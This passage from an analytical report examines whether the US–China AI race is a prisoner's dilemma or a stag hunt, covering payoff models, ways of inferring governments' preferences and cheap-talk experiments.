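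Governments also make statements to rivals strategically. A country that wants a compromise over territory may sound inflexible to get better terms, and German leaders before the Second World War made many peace offers that did not reflect their aims. (The theory of cheap talk covers these incentives.) Records of private discussions are often better evidence, because officials have less reason to misrepresent their aims there.

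Even sincere statements can fail to predict choices. Slovic and McDermott (2023), in *Vladimir Putin and the Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, describe a "prominence effect", in which people facing a hard trade-off choose the option that is best on the consideration that is easiest to defend. They argue that for governments this consideration is national security, and that strongly held humanitarian values tend to weaken or collapse when they conflict with it. Their example is President Obama, who in 2013 acknowledged real humanitarian interests in Syria but said that his "bottom line" had to be America's security.

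This is a serious problem for statements about AI. A leader can say that AI must be safe without giving anything up. Ranking R above T means giving up a possible military advantage for safety, the kind of trade-off in which Slovic and McDermott expect stated values to give way. A statement is better evidence if the speaker names the advantage and accepts its loss. The effect could also favour restraint if leaders came to see an AI accident as a security threat.

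Choices between values and security can also be unstable. Slovic and McDermott describe surveys that asked Americans whether to drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to end a war and protect 20,000 American troops. In a study still in progress in 2023, respondents could choose between a target where 100,000 civilians would die and one where 2 million would. Support for bombing one of the two, instead of continuing the ground war, rose by more than 40%. Apparently some people who would have rejected a single target accepted the smaller one because it looked better next to the larger one. Samuelson's approach requires consistent choices, and someone who prefers the ground war to the smaller bombing should not change her mind because a worse bombing is also available. The respondents were members of the public answering a hypothetical question, and leaders might choose more consistently. Still,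 the example is a reason not to treat choices as the true preferences and statements as noise.

### Assuming, observing and deducing preferences

Frieden (1999), in *Actors and Preferences in International Relations*, warned political scientists against confusing a preference with a strategy, which is a way of getting the best available outcome. In his example, a company would most like a quota on imports, would settle for a tariff, and likes having no protection least, while the government would rather have free trade. The company knows that the government would refuse a quota but grant a tariff, so it asks for a tariff and gets one. An observer might wrongly conclude that the company likes tariffs best and that the government wanted one. Similarly, a government that wants a strict cap on AI training might propose only an emergency hotline because it expects its rival to refuse anything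 more.

Whether the desire for a lead in AI counts as a preference or a strategy depends on where the analysis starts. A government may want a lead for its own sake, or only because it thinks a lead is the best protection against attack. If the two governments can only race or restrain, it ranks racing while the other restrains (T) above mutual restraint (R) in both cases. But if a treaty or a defensive technology offered the same protection, only a government that wanted the lead for its own sake would still insist on it.

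Frieden distinguishes three ways to establish a state's preferences. One is to assume them, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky do for their "normal" and "bad" governments. Assuming a ranking is fine for working out what it would imply, but cannot show which ranking a real government has. Frieden thinks it is reasonable to assume that nuclear powers in a crisis prefer victory without war to victory with war. The order of R and T is much less obvious.

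Observing preferences means inferring them from what a state does and says. The inference becomes circular if the analyst then uses the preferences to explain the same conduct. In Frieden's example, an analyst infers from American bargaining positions towards Japan that the United States prefers free trade, then explains those positions by that preference. It would be equally circular to infer from American racing that the United States ranks T first, then explain the racing by that ranking. The analyst can avoid this by inferring the ranking from one set of decisions and using it to predict another, preferably one where the rival ranking would lead to different choices.

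Frieden favours deducing preferences from a theory that links them to something easier to measure. For instance, if unprofitable companies want more protection from imports, an analyst can predict a company's trade preferences from its accounts. *The Manhattan Trap* similarly derives a ranking from the dangers of superintelligence. Deduction avoids circularity because the ranking does not come from the conduct it is meant to explain. However, deduction always starts from a more basic preference that the analyst has assumed or observed, and Frieden admits that political science has few theories that predict a nation's preferences from its characteristics.

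### Estimating payoffs from many cases

Political scientists have also tried to estimate payoffs statistically from large numbers of international crises. *Revealing Preferences* (Lewis and Schultz 2003) derives a method for this from a model of crisis bargaining. In a typical model, one state decides whether to challenge another, the other decides whether to give in, and if it resists, the challenger decides whether to fight or back down. The researcher lets each payoff depend on measurable factors, such as military strength, plus a random term for what the data miss. Solving the game gives the probability of each outcome for any set of weights on those factors, and the researcher chooses the weights that make the observed outcomes most probable.

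Lewis and Schultz allow states to have private information about their payoffs, so a challenge can change what the other side believes about the challenger. They compare their method with one based on Curtis Signorino's 1999 work, in which neither state has an informational advantage. That method uses a quantal response equilibrium, in which states choose better options more often than worse ones but sometimes make mistakes, and allow for each other's mistakes.

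A simplified version of these methods, applied to an AI race, shows why they need a lot of data. Suppose a government sometimes errs, and its log odds of choosing restraint equal the expected advantage of restraint over racing, q(R − T) − (1 − q)(P − S). The table gives results for the stag hunt government described earlier and for a prisoner's dilemma government with less at stake.

| | R − T | P − S | Chance of restraint at 60% trust | Chance of restraint at 90% trust |
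|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 1 | 2 | 45% | 67% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | −0.1 | 0.35 | 45% | 47% |

At 60% trust, the expression equals −0.2 for both governments, so decisions made at that level of trust would not distinguish the two, however many were observed. Decisions made at 90% trust would distinguish them, because at that level only the stag hunt government restrains more than half the time. To estimate the ranking, a researcher would therefore need many decisions made at different, known levels of trust, and would have to assume that the payoffs either stayed the same or changed with something measurable.

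Researchers usually cannot observe how much players trust each other. Aguirregabiria and Xie (2016), in *Identification of Biased Beliefs in Games of Incomplete Information Using Experimental Data*, describe two common ways around this. Some studies fix the payoffs and infer the beliefs. Others infer the payoffs by assuming equilibrium beliefs, meaning that players' expectations of each other are right on average. For AI, fixing the payoffs would assume the very rankings we are trying to infer. Assuming equilibrium beliefs would rule out governments systematically exaggerating each other's hostility, as they do in Jervis's spiral model. Aguirregabiria and Xie study laboratory games in which the experimenter varies the money at stake, but nobody can rerun the competition between the United States and China with different payoffs.

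That competition is also a single case. Its yearly decisions depend on one another, and the payoffs probably change as the technology does. If a government races every year, making racing more attractive in the model always improves the fit, under either ranking. Earlier races over battleships and missiles would add useful cases only if the same measurable factors shaped how governments ranked the outcomes then and now. The results would also depend on the researcher having chosen the right game. Lehtinen notes that experimenters who infer players' preferences by assuming that the players follow a theory cannot use the same results to test that theory.

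### Whose ranking is it?

All these methods treat a government as a single chooser, but its leaders, agencies and legislators may want different things. Sen (1999), in a Nobel lecture, asked how anyone can arrive at a coherent judgment that "the society prefers this to that" when its members have such different preferences and concerns. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that majority voting can fail to produce one. Suppose that three ministries with equal votes rank three of the outcomes as follows:

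| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence ministry | T | R | P |
| Foreign ministry | R | P | T |
| Industry ministry | P | T | R |

In a hypothetical government, the defence ministry prefers a lead to mutual restraint, and restraint to a race. The foreign ministry fears that a lead would provoke an attack, so it ranks restraint first and a lead last. The industry ministry wants fast progress and thinks foreign competition keeps domestic companies efficient, so it ranks a race first and restraint last. Two of the three ministries therefore prefer a lead to restraint, two prefer restraint to a race, and two prefer a race to a lead. The government has no consistent ranking under majority rule, so its decision depends on which two outcomes it compares last.

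Different parts of a government usually control different decisions rather than voting on them together: a legislature passes the budget, a commerce department writes the export rules, and a head of government negotiates with the rival. An observer who combined these decisions into one ranking might find it contradictory even though each body had been consistent. A better approach is to ask whose preferences would decide a particular choice, such as whether to keep an agreement when breaking it would give the state a lead. Elections can change the answer. Frieden recommends treating a new government with different preferences as the start of a new game, so evidence about one president's ranking may be of little use for inferring the next president's.

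Frieden thinks analysts should derive national preferences from the preferences of individuals, companies and groups, and a theory of how institutions combine them. He calls this a daunting path. He also warns against assuming that whoever benefits from a policy must have caused it. AI companies may profit from a race that officials support for military reasons, or would end if they trusted the rival.

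A company's racing is weak evidence about its government's ranking, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. The company competes for customers and investors with others in the same country, so it has reasons to build more capable models quickly whatever its government wants. A government that leaves its companies alone may approve of what they are doing, lack the votes to pass a law, or not have understood the danger. Subsidies for training runs are better evidence that the government has chosen to race, though not of why. Amodei's support for export controls shows what the head of one company wants. If officials adopt the policy, that is also evidence about the government, but their reasons may differ from his.

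## How do beliefs about AI's risks and rewards decide which game is played?

A government's payoff ranking depends on both what it wants and what it believes AI will do, so the ranking can change while the government's aims stay the same. For example, two officials who want the same things for their country can disagree about whether a lead in AI would be better than mutual restraint if one thinks a hurried project would probably end in disaster and the other thinks the danger is small and the reward enormous. Several formal models of an AI race show which beliefs lead to which game.

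### A prize, a handicap and a shared cost

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built one of the simplest of these models at RAND, an American research organisation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can substitute for human thinking in most economic and military tasks. In the model, exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. Each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace (restraint) and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risks (racing). Four numbers determine the payoffs:

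- A is the value of developing AGI first.
- B is the value of coming second and adopting AGI that the other country developed.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace comes first when the other accelerates. It is below one half.
- c is the cost of the extra danger from acceleration, such as misuse, loss of control or war. Both countries bear this cost if either accelerates.

If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. In this report's letters, the payoffs are:

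| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| R | 0.5A + 0.5B |
| T | (1 − x)A + xB − c |
| P | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |
| S | xA + (1 − x)B − c |

Accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first by 0.5 − x, whatever the other country does. Coming first is worth A − B more than coming second, so the expected gain from accelerating is k = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

If k is greater than c, a country prefers to accelerate even when its rival holds back, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is greater than k, it prefers to hold back when its rival does, and the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Mutual acceleration is an equilibrium in both games. Once one country accelerates, both bear the shared cost c, so the other would lose k by holding back without avoiding that cost.

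Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. Then k is 0.25 × 8, or 2, and the game depends on c:

| | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Stag hunt |
| c = 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |

These are the payoffs of the stag hunt and prisoner's dilemma governments in the earlier examples. The two governments could agree on the odds and on how much coming first and coming second are worth, and differ only in how dangerous they think acceleration is.

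### What racing reveals in this model

Abraham and colleagues do not calculate a trust threshold, but one follows from their payoffs. Subtracting one payoff from another gives R − T = c − k and P − S = k. The general formula for the threshold then becomes

q* = k / [(c − k) + k] = k/c.

A government that holds back loses k whatever its rival does, but it avoids a loss of c only if the rival also holds back, which has probability q. Holding back is therefore the better choice when qc is greater than k. In a prisoner's dilemma, k is greater than c, so no value of q is high enough.

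Racing reveals only that q is below k/c. All three of these governments race:

| k | c | Threshold q* | Trust q | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | none | 95% | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2 | 3 | 67% | 60% | Stag hunt |
| 2 | 20 | 10% | 5% | Stag hunt |

The third government thinks the danger is ten times as large as the expected gain from speed, but it races because it has almost no trust in its rival. An observer who sees it race learns one inequality with five unknowns: q, c, and the A, B and x that make up k. Even if the observer knew that k was 2 and q was 60%, they could conclude only that c was below 3.3, which leaves both games possible because the boundary between them is at c = 2.

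Behavior also changes little when a government's fears first cross that boundary. If c rises from 1.9 to 2.2, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, but the government still needs 91% trust before it holds back. Most governments would go on racing, so an outsider would see no sign that the ranking had changed.

### Beliefs that change the size of k and c

Much of the dispute over whether an AI race is worth winning is about A − B. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that the winner may not gain a decisive advantage over the losers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that some analysts expect espionage to erase any lead, and that Fearon doubts even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures protecting a nuclear deterrent. Babic and Wong's point that anyone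 can run an open model also suggests a smaller gap. If B were 8 instead of 2, k would fall from 2 to 0.5. A government with c = 1 would then be in a stag hunt with a threshold of 50%, even though its view of the danger had not changed. If coming second were better than coming first, k would be negative and restraint would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

Another disputed belief is that a second racer adds to the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that one accelerating country brings the whole cost, but they suggest that later work relax this assumption. If a second racer adds a further cost e, P falls by e and P − S becomes k − e. With k = 2, c = 3 and e = 1, the trust threshold drops from 67% to 50%. If e is greater than 2, restraint is the better choice even against a rival that races. A government that says "they will build it anyway" is in effect assuming that e is small.

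A government may also think c is negative because it expects faster progress to bring enough growth or medical benefit to outweigh the added danger. With c = −1, the payoffs are R = 6, T = 9, P = 7 and S = 5, which is deadlock. Abraham and colleagues call a negative c implausible because it would mean that uncontrolled AI was good for both countries. Their view of the danger is reasonable, but a government's ranking depends on what that government believes. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma exactly when c lies between 0 and k.

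Ordinary commercial gains can matter as much as the payoff from AGI itself. Abraham and colleagues extend the model to many rounds, with some chance of AGI in each and interim returns on investment until it arrives. For the stag hunt government with c = 3, R − T is only 1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year and both countries stick to their chosen pace, they collect interim returns for nine years on average before it arrives. T would then exceed R if racing alone earned just over 0.11 more per year than mutual restraint. A government could therefore fear AGI a good deal and still have prisoner's dilemma preferences because of the profits from lesser systems, especially if it expected AGI to take a long time.

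Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries assess the risks and rewards alike, and acknowledge that real countries may not. If A believes that c is 3 and B believes that it is 1, the result is the mixed pair described earlier, in which mutual racing is the only equilibrium. This can happen even if both governments want the same things. A also has to consider what B believes. If A knows that B thinks c is 1, it should have almost no trust in B, because B will race. Evidence of danger that only A sees lowers only A's threshold, whereas evidence that both governments see, and know the other has seen, lowers both thresholds and gives each a reason to trust the other more.

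### When the chance of catastrophe is high enough

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, models the danger as a probability. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. If one side builds it, then with probability p it loses control and both sides get D, a large negative number. Otherwise the builder gets W and the other side gets −W. If both build, each is equally likely to get there first, so the gains and losses from W cancel out and each side's expected payoff is pD.

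Building alone is worth (1 − p)W − p|D|, where |D| is the size of the loss from catastrophe. This is below 0, the value of mutual restraint, when

p > W / (W + |D|).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the probability of catastrophe is below a certain boundary, and a stag hunt when it is above. If catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the boundary is 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the boundary is 1%. The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, an opponent of AI safety advocates, who argued that restraint makes no sense unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%. In this model, the boundary is 50% only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good.

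The trust threshold has the same form as in the RAND model, with (1 − p)W as the gain from speed and p|D| as the shared cost:

| Probability of catastrophe | q* if catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good | q* if it is 99 times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 100% (boundary) |
| 5% | none | 19% |
| 10% | 100% (boundary) | 9% |
| 15% | 63% | 6% |
| 20% | 44% | 4% |
| 30% | 26% | 2% |

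The post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of AI takeover at 10% or more, and concludes that, by company leaders' own estimates, an agreement with China should be possible. But with a ratio of 9, a government that shared the 10% estimate would be exactly on the boundary, where it is indifferent even with complete trust. The conclusion is much stronger with a ratio of 99, but nobody has measured the ratio for any government. One commenter objected that a leader might value winning very highly, because superintelligence could let them live more or less forever instead of dying of old age.

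The post also finds, correctly for its model, that how bad it is to lose the race does not affect the boundary, because nobody loses if neither side builds. But it does affect how much a government in a stag hunt needs to trust the other side not to build. Suppose p is 20% and catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good. If losing goes from being as bad as winning is good to 3 times as bad, the trust needed rises from 44% to 62%.

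In the RAND model, by contrast, fear of losing can change the payoff ranking. With c = 3, lowering B from 2 to −4 raises k to 3.5 and turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. This is because restraint in the RAND model only means slowing down, so one country still comes second. Fear of coming second therefore gives a government a reason to cheat on an agreement to go slowly. If the agreement is instead that nobody builds superintelligence, and the government is certain that its rival will comply, that fear gives it no reason to cheat.

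### Why a government that fears catastrophe might still build

*The Manhattan Trap* starts from the assumptions of those who want the United States to race. They assume that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. The paper accepts these assumptions and argues that they make racing self-defeating:

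- A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project is finished.
- AI can give one state a decisive advantage only if it improves extremely quickly, which leaves little time to develop methods of control. A system that could defeat the strongest armed forces would also be the most dangerous one to lose control of.
- Even if the developers kept control, a small group would hold overwhelming power within its own country. In the United States, this could end the liberal democracy that the project was meant to protect.

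Each danger lowers T, and the paper concludes that together the dangers push T below R, which makes the race a trust dilemma (a stag hunt).

The threat of war is open to dispute. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, though they think an attack more likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. The argument about concentrated power depends on whose ranking of outcomes is used. Citizens have good reason to fear a small group with a superintelligence, but leaders who expect to belong to that group may not.

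In the paper's example, the United States is close to superintelligence and builds it despite a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States held back, there would be a 20% chance that China would build it, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. The paper treats these two outcomes as equally bad, so a government that cares only about avoiding them chooses the 10% risk over the 20% risk.

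This choice is compatible with ranking mutual restraint first. Suppose the worst result is worth −1, mutual restraint is worth 0, and a lead has no value of its own. Building lowers the expected payoff by 0.1 whether or not China is also trying to build, so T and P are both −0.1. If only China builds, the United States gets S = −1. The trust threshold is then 0.9/(0.1 + 0.9), or 90%. American trust is only 80%, so building has the higher expected payoff.

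The result would change if the government valued a lead at more than one ninth of the badness of catastrophe. T would then be above R, and the government would have prisoner's dilemma preferences. This threshold is the LessWrong boundary at a 10% risk. *The Manhattan Trap* largely avoids this possibility by assuming that states seek security and not dominance. It attributes the same assumption to advocates of racing, although it also quotes Amodei's call for democracies to use AI to "achieve robust military superiority". Amodei may want superiority only for security, but the paper's argument would not cover a government that wanted it for other reasons.

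The other change concerns defeat. If China's success were less than half as bad as catastrophe, a 20% chance of it would be better than a 10% chance of catastrophe, and the same government would hold back. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats defeat and catastrophe as equally bad in its model, but says this is probably unrealistic, since states would likely rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. It adds that correcting the assumption could make racing more tempting in some cases. A state that might lose a race has less to fear from entering it if defeat is survivable. But in the example above, the United States is about to finish, so milder defeat mainly makes it safer to hold back.

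The paper's illustrative payoff table appears to contain a slip. If one side cooperates and the other defects, one gets 2 and the other gets 0. By the usual convention, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, so the cooperator would get the 2. Cooperation would then be the better choice whatever the other side did, which contradicts the text. The table fits the text only if the first number is the column player's payoff. The payoffs are then R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, and the trust threshold is 1/9, or about 11%, whereas the paper's own example implies 90%. Both thresholds fit the paper's definition of a trust dilemma, but a government would almost always race if the threshold were 90% and seldom if it were 11%.

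### Models in which restraint can be the only equilibrium

In the RAND model, a country can never do better by holding back alone. In Roussel and colleagues' model it can, because the danger depends on the precautions of whichever state wins, so a state that pauses and still wins avoids the catastrophe.

They set the value of a safe win at 1 and measure the cost of losing control, C, against it. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. For two states that are exactly level, their formulas give these results:

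| Winner's advantage (1 = winner takes all) | Technological uncertainty | Preemption (only a race is stable) | Trust (a race or a pause is stable) | Safe Harmony (only a pause is stable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |

A smaller prize makes a pause easier to sustain, as in the RAND model. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also helps, because a state that cuts corners is then less sure it will benefit.

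When one state is ahead of the other, the two can rank outcomes differently even if they agree about the danger. Suppose the winner takes the whole prize, uncertainty is 0.1, and the frontrunner would win 88% of contests run at an equal pace. If C is 1, the frontrunner would keep to a mutual pause but the laggard would break it, so both race. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses even though the laggard races, a situation called Subversion. An analyst who knew only how dangerous each government thought AI was would miss the difference in their rankings.

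The 15% figure comes from surveys of AI researchers. In one, between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 respondents saw at least a 10% chance of disasters of this magnitude. If a government put the risk at 5%, C would have to exceed 2.9 instead of 1.6 before a mutual pause became stable for level states in the first row of the table, even though racing at this lower risk also brings a smaller gain in speed.

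Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study a race that unfolds over time. Two firms can change speed at any moment, and safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves, which means slowing or pausing so that safety research can keep up. Each firm's profits grow with its own capabilities at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β. If g is the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed, the outcome depends on an overall measure of disaster risk:

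- If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing from a level start is not.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

At low risk, the firms race because both earn more from joint racing than from joint pacing. This report calls that deadlock, not a prisoner's dilemma. At intermediate risk, both prefer joint pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. The width of this range is (1 − g)β, so it grows with the harm each firm suffers from the other's progress. At high risk, a leader gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

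The paper models companies that maximise profits. Fudenberg and Koh say only that they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The firms in the model lose only their own profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also took the harm to society into account. Governments presumably would, at least in part, which would make pacing more likely at any given level of risk. But governments may also gain military power from a lead, which the profit formula does not include.

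*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a preemptive strike each make the competition worse. Cooperation against the spread of AGI can become possible only when Root adds cumulative dangers such as misuse and loss of control. Defection in this model means sabotaging a rival. A government might refuse to sabotage its rival and still develop AI as fast as it could, so its preferences about sabotage would not determine how it ranks R and T.

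### Have governments come to fear AI more?

In all these models, restraint is possible if the danger is large enough relative to the prize. In the models by Abraham and colleagues and by Roussel and colleagues, restraint is also easier to sustain when a lead is worth less. None of the models measures how large either government believes the danger or the prize to be. Abraham and colleagues' paper gives no estimates of c or k, so it does not show that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, despite its title. Its preface suggests that incentives will keep favouring acceleration until countries design ways to coordinate, but the equations alone cannot support that claim.

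Roussel and colleagues do look for evidence of beliefs. They acknowledge that states act on their perception of the danger and argue that this perception is rising, so a moratorium may be closer than people assume. Their evidence comes mostly from 2023 and 2024:

- In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. It gathered over 30,000 signatures. Two months later, hundreds of researchers and the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to that from pandemics and nuclear war.
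- In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Americans thought that AI posed risks to humanity.
- The Biden administration required developers to share safety test results with the government. Twenty-eight countries signed a declaration at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain, and several governments founded AI safety institutes.

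The letters and polls record the views of researchers, executives and the American public. Public concern has not faded since. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* cites an October 2025 poll in which 53% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would someday destroy humanity. Yet Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has said it is determined to remove regulatory barriers to winning the race. Public opinion may affect what a government eventually does, but here it has been a poor guide to what the government believes. The polls also provide no evidence about China, although a mutual pause requires both states to be sufficiently afraid of losing control of AI.

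C is the ratio of the harm from losing control to the value of a safe win, so even a reliable measure of fear would supply only half of what the model requires. A new system that impresses officials may raise their estimates of both, and if both doubled, C would not change. The polls that Roussel and colleagues cite cover the danger but not how it compares with a lead over China.

The government actions are better evidence, but they fit either ranking. A country can share test results and found a safety institute without giving up its lead. A government with prisoner's dilemma preferences might well do both, because it also wants its own systems to work safely. These measures show that some governments took the danger seriously enough to study it, which is some evidence that c is above zero but does not show that c is above k.

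Rendall and colleagues instead expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. This is also a prediction, not a measurement. If it is right, the game would not necessarily be a prisoner's dilemma, because a government that does not believe in superintelligence will discount both its rewards and its dangers. The government's ranking would then depend on what it expects from the AI it does believe in, such as better weapons and faster growth, and on how dangerous it thinks those systems are.

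## How much do governments' statements reveal?

A government could say publicly how dangerous it thinks AI is and whether it would hold back if its rival did, but a government that wants a lead also has reasons to sound cautious. Economists study this problem as "cheap talk", meaning statements that carry no direct penalty and bind no one.

### When cheap talk can inform

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that a speaker can have a reason to be honest even when lying carries no direct penalty, because the listener's mistaken response could hurt the speaker. It also argues that being able to talk doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In the paper's example, Sally knows her own ability, and an employer must give her either a demanding job or an undemanding one. If she would be miserable in a job that doesn't match her ability, she tells the truth and the employer can believe her. If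 she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better, she claims high ability in either case and the employer learns nothing.

In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed the case between these extremes, in which the speaker wants to exaggerate only a little. Suppose a government's readiness for restraint is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. It wants its rival to think the figure is 0.1 higher than it is, and the rival acts on its best estimate. The rival can't trust a precise claim, because the government would inflate it. But it can trust a choice between "low" (below 0.3) and "high" (above 0.3). The rival estimates 0.15 after hearing "low" and 0.65 after "high". A government at exactly 0.3 would like the rival to think 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates, so no government gains by using the wrong word. If the government wanted to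 seem 0.25 higher or more, the rival could learn nothing from its statements. Vague diplomatic language can therefore be informative, because its vagueness may remove the incentive to lie.

Even honest talk conveys information only if the listener pays attention. Every cheap talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the listener ignores the speaker and the speaker has no reason to say anything meaningful. Farrell and Rabin think this is absurd between people who share a language and have no reason to lie, but it is less absurd between rival governments.

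### Aumann's argument

Farrell and Rabin suggest two tests for a statement such as "we will hold back". The statement is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to do what it says when they expect the listener to believe it. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise of restraint fails both tests. In a stag hunt it is self-committing, because a government that expects its rival to hold back prefers to hold back as well. But in 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out that it may not be self-signaling. A frightened stag hunt government that has decided to race still does better if its rival holds back, so it too will promise restraint. The payoffs used throughout show the problem:

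| | R | T | P | S | Gain from the rival's restraint if racing (T − P) | Gain from the rival's restraint if holding back (R − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Under either ranking, a government that races gains 2 if its rival holds back, so it has reason to seek an agreement on restraint even if it plans to race. Aumann concluded that an agreement to cooperate therefore conveys no information about what the players will do. In the RAND model, the gain from the rival's restraint is T − P, the payoff from racing alone minus the payoff when both race. This equals k, the expected gain from speed, so the argument applies whenever a country would rather come first than second.

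Farrell and Rabin acknowledged the force of Aumann's criticism but suspected that talk would help anyway. Farrell had earlier suggested that it matters whether a player speaks before or after choosing a move. The criticism is compelling if she chooses first. But if she speaks first, she may expect the other player to believe her, and then keeping her word is her best move.

### What players did in the laboratory

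Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested the argument on 160 volunteers at the University of Manchester. Each played ten rounds for money, against a different person every time. In half the sessions, both players first completed the sentence "I intend to choose" and then chose freely. One game had R = 1,000, T = 800, P = 800 and S = 0, so a player who defected gained nothing from the other's cooperation and had no reason to lie. The other game changed T to 900 and P to 700, so a player who defected did gain from the other's cooperation and had a reason to lie, which is Aumann's problem.

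| | No reason to lie (T = P) | Aumann's problem (T > P) |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated, without messages | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both cooperated, with messages | 70% | 18.5% |
| Messages that promised cooperation | 86% | 81% |
| Mutual promises that both players kept | 93% | 25% |

Players promised cooperation about equally often in both games, but in Aumann's game they usually broke their agreements. To prefer cooperation in that game, a player had to be more than 87.5% sure that the opponent would cooperate. Only about half of opponents did so after an exchange of promises, so the most profitable strategy was to promise cooperation and then defect.

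*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000) got almost the opposite result from 252 participants in Barcelona. In each pair, one player marked an intended move on a slip of paper and the other read it. The three stag hunts they played all had Aumann's problem, and the trust thresholds ranged from two thirds to seven eighths. In some sessions the sender chose a move before writing the message, and in others the game was a prisoner's dilemma.

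| | Senders who promised cooperation | Promises that senders kept | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no message | – | – | 16% |
| Stag hunt, message before move | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, move before message | 82% | 57% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before move | 79% | 10% | 2% |

The payoffs do not explain the difference between the two studies, because when Charness repeated the experiment with the Manchester payoffs, both players still cooperated 84% of the time. One possible explanation is that both players sent messages in Manchester but only one did in Barcelona, and two simultaneous promises may be harder to interpret than one. Yet in an earlier experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues, on a game without Aumann's problem, messages from both players produced more cooperation than messages from one (90% against 53%). A handwritten promise may also feel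 more binding than a typed one, although handwritten promises did little to stop players from defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. Or the Barcelona students may have expected more trust from each other. Charness reached no firm conclusion about the cause.

Governments' situation resembles the less encouraging versions of these experiments, because both sides make statements, often after approving the budgets and data centres that the statements concern. In Barcelona, when senders had already chosen their actions before sending a message, those who promised to cooperate had done so every time in one group of six players but only 7% of the time in another.

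An outsider studying governments doesn't know which game they are playing. Charness did not ask whether promises help identify the game, but the experiments offer some evidence. Suppose the outsider thinks a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma equally likely, and hears a player promise to cooperate. In the experiments, 95% of senders made this promise in the stag hunt and 79% in the prisoner's dilemma, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.2, and the probability of a stag hunt rises from 50% to 55%. Promises in Barcelona were therefore weak evidence that the game was a stag hunt, even though they predicted very well what players would do in a known stag hunt. Refusals to promise were rarer but stronger evidence. They occurred 5% of the time in the stag hunt and 21% in the prisoner's dilemma, so a refusal would raise the probability of a prisoner's dilemma from 50% to 82%.

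### Why a government that wants restraint might talk tough

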